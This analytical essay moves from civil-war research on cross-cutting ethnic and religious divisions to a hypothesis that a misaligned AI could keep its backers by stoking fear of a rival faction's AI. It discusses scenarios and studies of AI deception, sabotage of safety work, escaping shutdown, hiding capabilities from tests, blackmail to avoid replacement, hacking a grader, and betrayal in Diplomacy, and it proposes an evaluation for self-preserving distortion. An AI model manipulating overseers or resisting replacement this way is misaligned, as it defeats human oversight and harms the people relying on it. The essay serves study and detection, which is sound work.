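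The ties may also be a result of peace. People from different groups are more likely to marry, trade and live side by side if their groups have not been killing each other. War drives minorities out of mixed areas, so region and ethnicity coincide afterward even if they didn't before. Most of the surveys behind the scores date from the 1980s or later, when many of the wars had already begun. Selway found that religious and ethnic scores changed little in countries with more than one survey, which is some reassurance, but where people live can change much faster than what they believe.

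Later researchers disagree about which divisions matter. Oxford Research Group's *Language Religion and Ethnic Civil Wars* (2016) reports that language differences are tied to armed conflict disproportionately more often than religious differences. Monica Toft has since presented new data suggesting a rise in religious civil wars, but Bormann, Cederman and Vogt (2024) dispute several of her claims in *Getting Religion Wrong*. If language matters more, a country whose ethnic groups share a religion but not a language may be less safe than its score for ethnicity and religion implies.

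Cross-cutting ties may also change the kind of war a country has. *Ethnicity, class, and civil war* (2016) argues that ethnic conflict is likely where ethnic groups differ greatly in wealth but members of the same group are about equally rich. Where the groups have similar overall wealth and each contains both rich and poor, conflict is more likely to follow class. Data from more than 100 countries support this. Class divisions that cut across ethnicity could therefore protect a country from ethnic war while making a revolution more likely.

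### Leaders and gunmen who single out one identity

Leaders in a cross-cut society have more than one division to exploit, and they stress whichever one gives them a winning coalition. If a Blue Alpha ruler finds that Blues no longer fear Greens, he can try to make Alphas fear Betas instead. Once favors depend on religion alone, Alphas have as much to lose from a Beta ruler as Blues once did from a Green one, and the Blue Alpha ruler can take 2.57 from each Alpha. Cross-cutting ties therefore limit fear only while both identities matter.

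Rulers have often used religion in this way. In *Religion, Rulers, and Conflict*, Coşgel, Miceli and Yıldırım (2023) assembled data on religion and government since the year 1000. They trace today's civil conflicts to past religious divisions combined with rulers who could exploit them by favoring people of their own faith. By their account, the present number and size of religious groups don't explain the effect.

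Ordinary people may still reject the alliance a leader offers. In *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Conflict*, Robertson and Pop-Eleches surveyed 2,700 people in Kyrgyzstan in the months after a major outbreak of ethnic violence in 2010. They argue that the structure of a society's divisions affects how people respond to such offers, and so which divisions shape politics.

Violence gives people less choice about which of their identities matters. A man at a roadblock may be a Muslim, a teacher and a supporter of the governing party, but the gunmen may care only about his language or surname. Cederman and colleagues (2020) argue that when government forces attack civilians because of their ethnicity, they create new grievances and make more people willing to join a rebellion. If such attacks reduced s from 50 to 10 percent in the worked example, the ruler could take 2.31 from each supporter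 instead of 1.29. A leader can therefore also benefit from provoking ethnic violence because it makes his supporters' other ties to the rival group seem worthless.

### Mali since 2012

Mali's recent history is hard for the theory to explain. In January 2012 Tuareg separatists began a rebellion in the north. Soldiers overthrew the president in March, and within weeks the separatists and their jihadist allies controlled the northern half of the country. The jihadists soon drove the separatists out of the main towns. French troops pushed the jihadists back in 2013, but the fighting later spread to central Mali, where militias and other armed groups killed Fulani and Dogon civilians. In March 2019 gunmen thought to belong to a Dogon militia killed more than 150 people in the Fulani village of Ogossagou.

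Neither joking kinship nor Islam, the religion of nearly all Malians, prevented these conflicts. But ethnicity coincided with region and occupation. The Tuareg live mostly in the north, so their rebellion set a region as well as an ethnic group against the government. In central Mali many Fulani are herders and most Dogon are farmers, so a quarrel over grazing land can easily become an ethnic one. Gubler and Selway's argument about region fits the Tuareg rebellion well. However, someone who knew only that ethnicity and religion cut across each other in Mali would have expected a much safer country.

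Dunning and Harrison's result can still be right, because they studied voters in Bamako and a rebellion needs only a few thousand fighters. Afrobarometer, a survey organization, reported in a May 2025 headline that Malians put their national identity above their ethnic one, which is evidence against a general collapse into ethnic hostility. But a herder who thinks of himself as Malian first may still turn to other Fulani for protection if soldiers assume from his surname that he is a jihadist.

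## How an AI could keep human backers through fear of a rival's AI

The ruler in a fear-of-replacement model could be an AI system. People who distrust it might keep it running because they think dropping it would leave a rival's AI in control.

In this hypothesis, a faction is any group, such as a state, company or party, that decides together whether an AI keeps running. The AI's gain is anything it gets by staying in use that the faction would rather not give it, such as computing power, freedom from monitoring or influence over the design of its successor. The alternative the faction fears is lasting dominance by a rival faction and its AI. The danger is greatest if the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

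### How much loss a faction would accept

Padró i Miquel's support condition has a simple one-step counterpart. Suppose a faction's future is worth 100 to it, and dominance by the rival would cost it D. Let q_keep be the chance of that dominance if the faction keeps its AI, and q_drop the chance if it drops the AI. The faction will accept an expected loss L from keeping the AI as long as

L ≤ (q_drop − q_keep)D

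If dropping the AI would raise the chance of rival dominance from 10 to 40 percent, and dominance would mean a loss of 50, the faction will accept a loss of up to 15 (0.3 × 50) to keep the AI. If someone persuades the faction that the loss from dominance would be 90, it will accept up to 27, even though the AI has become no safer or more useful. If both factions drop their AIs at the same time and the chance of dominance stays at 10 percent, the faction will accept no loss to keep its AI.

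The loss could be steady, as when the AI takes money or secrets, or it could be a risk of catastrophe. If the AI might take everything the faction has, a limit of 15 means the faction will accept up to a 15 percent risk of that. Fear of the rival therefore raises the standard of evidence for shutting the AI down. To get it shut down, researchers who suspected it would have to convince their leaders that the risk was above 15 percent, or above 27 percent once the leaders feared the rival more.

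A company might also keep a suspect AI simply because it makes money. One way to tell this motive from fear is to ask whether the company would drop its AI if its rival verifiably dropped its own. A company acting out of fear should be willing to, while one that wanted the profits would still hesitate.

### Fear in models of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed how hostility between developers can make them careless. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

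A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The loss of 50 out of 100 from dominance in the earlier example corresponds to an enmity of 0.5.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The two effects balance at

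s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this is more than 1. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster with two teams when μ is 1.

| Enmity (e) | Neither team knows either team's capability | Both teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |

More competitors can also add to the danger. When five teams know nothing about anyone's capability, an enmity of 0.5 produces a 60 percent risk.

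In this model, a leading team that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. An AI could therefore make its backers less cautious by accurately reporting a rival's progress. However, the AI in the model is only a prize. It can't try to stay in use or influence how much the teams hate each other, so the model explains why people might build a dangerous AI better than why they would keep one.

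*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes a choice that fits the support condition more closely. In this scenario, the United States is about to develop superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, as it would at any risk of losing control below 20 percent.

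Katzke and Futerman think this kind of race is self-defeating. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence could overpower any army, and an AI that powerful would also threaten the state that built it. They conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state does better on average by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

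This conclusion depends on a state gaining little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each state would race whatever the other did. Backers could therefore keep an AI in use because they believed they could win safely, as well as because they feared losing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two states in which the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence can exceed the value of winning. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both consider catastrophe bad enough, they pause without having to trust each other. If they consider it less bad, each may pause only if it expects the other to, or the leading state may pause alone while the one behind keeps racing. The states act on how bad they think catastrophe would be, so an AI that seemed safer than it was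 could keep its backers even if their fear of the rival stayed the same.

### Two scenarios with a suspect AI

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes such a case at a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Researchers find signs that its most advanced AI, Agent-4, is misaligned and sabotaging their safety work. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

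Agent-4 then designs a successor to serve its own interests. The successor persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries speed up their military buildup under the AIs' guidance. The two AIs eventually propose a peace agreement that replaces them with a single AI, supposedly loyal to both countries. It actually serves the two AIs, and it later kills almost everyone.

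The committee's vote fits the fear hypothesis, but the American president's later decision fits it less well. He refuses the Chinese leader's offer of unprecedented concessions in return for a pause because his side is winning, which looks more like ambition than fear. In an alternative ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers stop the AI's copies from communicating freely, question isolated versions of it, and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company then shuts the AI down. Both endings start from the same evidence and the same two-month lead, so even in the story, fear of China doesn't determine how the committee votes.

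*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario written with the AI Futures Project, contains a more direct argument for divide and rule. In this version, the United States orders Agent-4's shutdown, but copies of it escape. Agent-4 then contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It admits they have reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust the United States even less, because American superintelligence would turn them into permanent client states. It also warns that any country that refuses its help will fall behind those that accept.

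The United States responds by threatening sanctions and offering a more trustworthy AI, Elara-3. The US sets aside 15 percent of its AI computing power for countries that let American inspectors into their large data centers. Many countries accept, but more than a dozen others, including India and Brazil, refuse because they would still depend on the United States. Meanwhile, Agent-4 secretly helps criminals and terrorists, which makes governments more eager for its help against them.

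These stories are invented and can't show how likely such events are, but the second identifies where the strategy would work best. Agent-4 looks for governments that have no advanced AI of their own, because the United States and China each have another system and lose less by cutting Agent-4 off.

### Whether the AI needs its backers

Mobutu needed soldiers and officials to stay in power. An AI that runs on other people's computers also needs those people to supply chips and electricity and to leave it switched on, though it may not always need them.

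*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is mainly about people who use AI to seize power. Its summary points out that even dictators currently rely on others, since armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. If AI could do those jobs, a ruler would no longer need human supporters. A misaligned AI wouldn't need them either, so it would have no reason to frighten people into backing it.

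The hypothesis therefore applies only while an AI is valuable enough that its backers fear being without it but too weak to do without them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models when this period might end. In this model, an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them at most the share of resources that their cooperation adds to its output, unless they can also harm its interests.

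Suppose people need 20 percent of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI could produce 70 percent as much without them, it would give up to 30 percent to keep their help, so both sides can benefit from a deal. If it could produce 90 percent as much alone, it would give at most 10 percent, and people would be worse off than before.

Even an AI that depends on people can exploit divisions among them. Mohseni shows that if any of several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, each gets only what it would have had without an agreement. Two states that could both host the AI would compete by offering it better terms. Fear could weaken their position further, because each might accept bad terms to keep the AI from helping the other.

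However, an AI that needs human support might do better by uniting people. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes an AI that builds a broad base of support and gradually changes a society's values, without directly seeking physical power. Such an AI would gain less from fear between factions, since taking one side could turn the other against it.

### Whether backers can switch

A company that replaces one AI with another keeps its data centers, staff and customers, whereas an ethnic group that removes its leader may lose the state. If a good substitute is ready, switching AIs might raise the chance that a rival dominates only from 10 to 15 percent. The faction in the first example would then accept a loss of 2.5, compared with 15 without a substitute.

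To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This would also make a suspect AI easier to replace. But competition between AIs is a limited safeguard. In Mohseni's model, it raises people's share only up to the value of their cooperation, which falls to zero once AIs no longer need them.

A substitute may also be less capable. In the alternative ending of *AI 2027*, the company replaces Agent-4 with a more transparent system that speeds up research 20-fold instead of 70-fold, and the company's Chinese competitor catches up. A substitute may be misaligned too if developers trained it in much the same way.

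Backers may still overestimate what they would lose by stopping. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks slowing American development would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. His group now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China doesn't yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and that an American effort to win could provoke the race Americans fear. If dropping the AI raised the chance of rival dominance only to 20 percent, the faction would accept a loss of 5.

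### One AI on both sides

An ethnic ruler depends on one group and can't also lead its rival, but copies of one AI can work for both sides at once. With the numbers from the first example, an AI serving two factions could take 15 from each by keeping them afraid of each other. If it also advised both governments, it could shape what each knew about the other.

That position would be fragile. If a faction learned that its AI was secretly working with its rival's AI, it would see that keeping its own gave it no protection. The chance of dominance would be the same whether it kept the AI or dropped it, so it would accept no loss to keep it.

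Separate AIs might cooperate in the same way. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that misaligned AIs would unite against people, though some people have suggested playing them off against one another because their goals would probably conflict. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4, its Chinese ally and Elara-3 agree to divide outer space among themselves and the Americans, and the governments hosting Agent-4 never hear about the deal.

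AIs that wanted to cooperate would face the same problem as two ethnic groups that would both gain from a pact but can't trust each other to keep it. In the scenario, each misaligned AI would betray its partner if it could seize power alone. They cooperate at first because neither can, and later because all three AIs design another AI to enforce their agreement. If real AIs couldn't find a way to enforce an agreement, people would have a better chance of dividing them.

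### Whether backers would notice the loss

People in Padró i Miquel's model know what they pay in taxes, but an AI's backers may not know how much it is taking from them. If they would tolerate a loss of 15 but notice only a quarter of what they lose, the AI can take 60 before they object.

Testing might not reveal the danger either. Mohseni considers developers who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are fairly rare and lose little by hiding their ability, all of them will hide it, including the well-aligned ones. A test that finds only modest ability is therefore not reassuring, and catching an AI hiding its ability doesn't prove that it is misaligned. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's successor builds a tool that passes every test but falsely reports that the AI's thoughts are harmless.

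Fear of a rival's AI matters most when the evidence about the backers' own AI is worrying but inconclusive, as it is when the committee votes in *AI 2027*. An AI that deceived its backers completely wouldn't need to frighten them, because they would see no danger in keeping it.

Leaders may also make themselves unable to check their AI. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. Such a leader would have reason to keep a suspect AI because he would fear both foreign rivals and the people he had used it against.

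### How far the analogy goes

The hypothesis is worth taking seriously because the AI would need to do so little. It doesn't have to win its backers' trust or hide all its faults, and the rivalry it benefits from may exist already. Its backers can also be acting sensibly. In the first example, each faction is right to keep its AI if it expects the other to do the same. If the AIs take as much as the factions will tolerate, each faction expects to lose 20, with 15 going to its own AI and 5 coming from a 10 percent chance of losing 50 to the rival. If both factions gave up their AIs, each would expect to lose only 5.

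The most serious objection is that a misaligned AI that took over might treat its backers no better than their enemies, whereas an ethnic ruler at least treats his supporters better than a rival would. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped control could end up ruling over states. Keeping the AI could therefore protect the faction from its rival but expose it to rule by the AI. That gamble can still be reasonable when the risk of takeover is small, but it becomes a bad one as the risk grows, however much the faction fears its rival.

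The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for a government or company that has no good substitute for its AI, faces a rival with advanced AI, and can't confirm its suspicions about its own system. A leading state with several capable AIs has much less to fear from dropping one. If it kept a suspect system anyway, the reason would more likely be profit or the hope of winning than fear.

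## Rivalry and fear in decisions about AI so far

Showing that an AI was keeping its backers through fear would require evidence that the backers accepted risks because of a rival, that the AI could change how much they feared that rival, and that it did so for its own ends. By December 2026 there was plenty of evidence that people cite rivals as a reason to take risks, and some evidence that AI systems can shift political beliefs. There was no public evidence of an AI stirring up rivalry to keep itself in use.

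### Rivals as a reason for speed

Governments and AI companies have often argued that they must move quickly. In March 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sent the US government proposals for a national AI plan. It argued that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shown that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. It also warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese companies could train on any data they liked while American ones could not use copyrighted works. The White House published the plan that July as *Winning the Race*. It called for fewer regulations on AI developers, arguing that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

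Such statements don't show how afraid the people making them are. OpenAI was defending itself against copyright lawsuits at the time, so it had a reason to stress the Chinese threat whether or not it was afraid.

Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, has cited competition from authoritarian states as a reason not to stop building AI, but not as a reason against slowing down. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building AI might simply leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His two other reasons were AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and he added that Anthropic would stop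 if it lost that belief.

Critics have attacked this position from both sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected to slowing down at all. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. Bauschard asked which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. These are good questions because people who overestimate the danger of a Chinese lead will accept too much risk.

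### Moves toward joint limits

OpenAI has held back alone, which no company would do if fear of a rival were all that mattered. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a system. OpenAI says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It did not say how far this set it back. A short pause may have set it back only a little, in which case it is weak evidence of what the company would do if caution meant losing its lead.

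OpenAI has since tried to get its competitors to accept the same limits. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies. On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company pass each limit only after showing it has adequate safeguards. They argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind. Constantin pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

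OpenAI suggested measuring progress toward a limit by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity reflects pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, but not the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in this one. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarized them:

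- The score misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, but o3 was more capable overall, with 149 points on Anthropic's internal scale compared with 137. A limit based on prediction would have stopped the weaker model first.
- Companies could cheat almost for free, by changing how they train a model so that its score gets worse while the model stays just as capable.
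- A limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned AI.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

This technical dispute matters because a joint limit removes fear only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping to it. In the earlier example, a faction would accept a loss of 15 to keep its AI, because dropping it alone would raise the chance of rival dominance from 10 to 40 percent. Suppose both factions agree to drop their AIs, but each sees a one-in-three chance that the other will secretly keep its own. A faction that drops its AI then faces a 20 percent chance of rival dominance, and would still accept a loss of 5 to avoid that risk. If companies could cheat on the measure without being caught,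 much of the fear might remain despite the agreement.

Amodei's proposal deals more directly with checking whether companies keep their commitments. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, do this checking, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for its competitors, and had begun working with such evaluators by November.

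#### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments moved toward cooperation on AI safety and then away from it within weeks. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that they also agreed to a regular dialogue on the subject, due to meet by November. Days later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), and instead announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

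The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

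None of this limits how capable either country's AI may become. A channel for reporting incidents could still reduce fear by letting each government learn whether an alarming event was an accident or an attack. It would also give both governments information that doesn't depend on their own AI systems.

#### Public opinion

Americans seem less willing than their government to give up safety for faster AI development. Gallup surveyed 3,128 US adults in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition against China. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

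Gallup's answer options contrasted safety with speed but did not include a warning that a slower America might fall behind China. Adding that warning for half of the respondents would test the fear hypothesis better. If support for safety rules were much lower in that half, the difference would measure how much risk people accept because of the rival.

### How far chatbots change political opinions

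*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and 19 AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after a short conversation.

A system that the researchers had optimized for persuasion shifted people's views by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among those who initially disagreed. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of conversations remained. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by as much as 27 percent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive systems persuaded people by making many factual claims, but they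 were less accurate. About 30 percent of the optimized system's claims were inaccurate.

Opinions about candidates in a national election can be harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the main candidates before elections. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland the following year, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points.

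Suppose an AI caused a shift of that size by convincing its backers that dropping it would give the rival a 50 percent chance of dominance instead of 40. They would then accept a loss of 20 to keep the AI, up from 15. If two-fifths of the shift remained after a month, they would still accept a loss of 17, and an AI that advised them every day could keep renewing the shift.

However, these experiments measured agreement with opinions, not estimates of danger. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, whereas a government deciding whether to keep an AI would have intelligence agencies, competing advisers and strong reasons to check what it was told. But the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may persuade better.

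A study of conspiracy beliefs suggests that an honest AI adviser might also help two rival groups correct exaggerated fears of each other. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

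### Playing rivals against each other in Diplomacy

Managing a rivalry between several people is harder than persuading one person. The board game Diplomacy tests this skill. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Nobody can win without allies, but the rules don't require players to keep their promises.

In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI that played 40 games in an online league against people who didn't know it was an AI. It ranked in the top 10 percent of players who had played more than one game. Meta had trained it to be largely honest, but Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) found in *AI deception* that it sometimes planned betrayals. Playing France, it agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England protection there, and told Germany once England believed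 the promise.

General-purpose chatbots can do something similar without special training. *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (Duffy, 2025) describes games played only by AI models. In one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning with the support of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's o3 persuaded Claude to change sides by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, then betrayed Claude and won.

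These games come closer than the persuasion experiments to what the fear hypothesis requires. In both, an AI told different players different things and gained from the conflict between them. But Diplomacy rewards this behavior, and the developers had told the models to win. The games are evidence that AI systems can exploit a rivalry, but not that they would when their users wanted something else. The games also last only hours or days, so betrayed players have little chance to compare what they were told.

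### The search for a real case

As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of an AI inflaming a rivalry between human groups so that one of them would keep it running, but several events resemble part of the hypothesis.

In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a large group of AI agents acted against their developers' wishes by attacking computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei described them as acting like a fanatically devoted collective, and feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The agents broke into computers but reportedly avoided tricking people, and nothing in Amodei's account suggests that they tried to set one human group against another.

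**An AI resisting replacement.** In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many threatened to expose him, including Claude Opus 4, which did so in 96 percent of trials in one version of the test. The models did act to stay in use, but they did it through blackmail, and the test was designed to leave them few other options.

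When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company soon restored it for paying customers. They objected because they were attached to the model or because it suited their work, not because they feared a rival's AI.

In June 2025 OpenAI reported that accounts probably run from China had used ChatGPT to write posts on both sides of divisive American political issues. The AI helped stir up conflict, but people chose that goal and stood to benefit from it.

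Private conversations between officials and AI systems could include a case of manipulation that nobody has noticed or disclosed. The lack of known cases is therefore stronger evidence against crude, repeated manipulation than against an AI occasionally making a rival sound slightly more dangerous.

#### Why rivalry is not evidence of manipulation

The United States and China would be competing over AI even if no AI had ever tried to influence them. They were already rivals in trade, technology and military power, and companies had commercial reasons to talk up the race. Alarm about a rival is therefore about as likely without manipulation by an AI as with it, so it is very weak evidence of such manipulation.

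Rivalry still matters, because an AI would have little fear to exploit if its backers had no rival. Mobutu did not create ethnic mistrust in Zaire, and its existence does not prove that he was exploiting it at any given moment. Similarly, investigators would need evidence about what an AI did to show that it was exploiting its backers' fear.

#### What a case would look like

In a convincing case, an AI would have given its backers a more alarming account of a rival than its own information supported. The distortion would have to help the AI stay in use, and nobody must have asked for it. Records of the AI's reasoning or its messages to other systems might show why the AI distorted its account. The evidence would be especially strong if the AI gave each of two rival groups a frightening account of the other.

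Researchers could test for the same behavior by giving an AI a file of intelligence about a rival and asking how likely the rival is to gain a dangerous lead. In half of the trials, they would also tell the AI that its users planned to replace it. If its average estimate were 20 percent without this news and 35 percent with it, the news would have raised the estimate even though the evidence about the rival was the same.

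The test would need two further comparisons. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so researchers would have to vary how worried the users seemed, to check that the AI wasn't just echoing them. They would also have to tell some copies that the replacement was newer and more capable. An AI might raise its estimate just because it honestly thought its replacement would be worse, but that increase should disappear when the replacement is better. If the estimate rose either way, self-preservation would be a more likely explanation.
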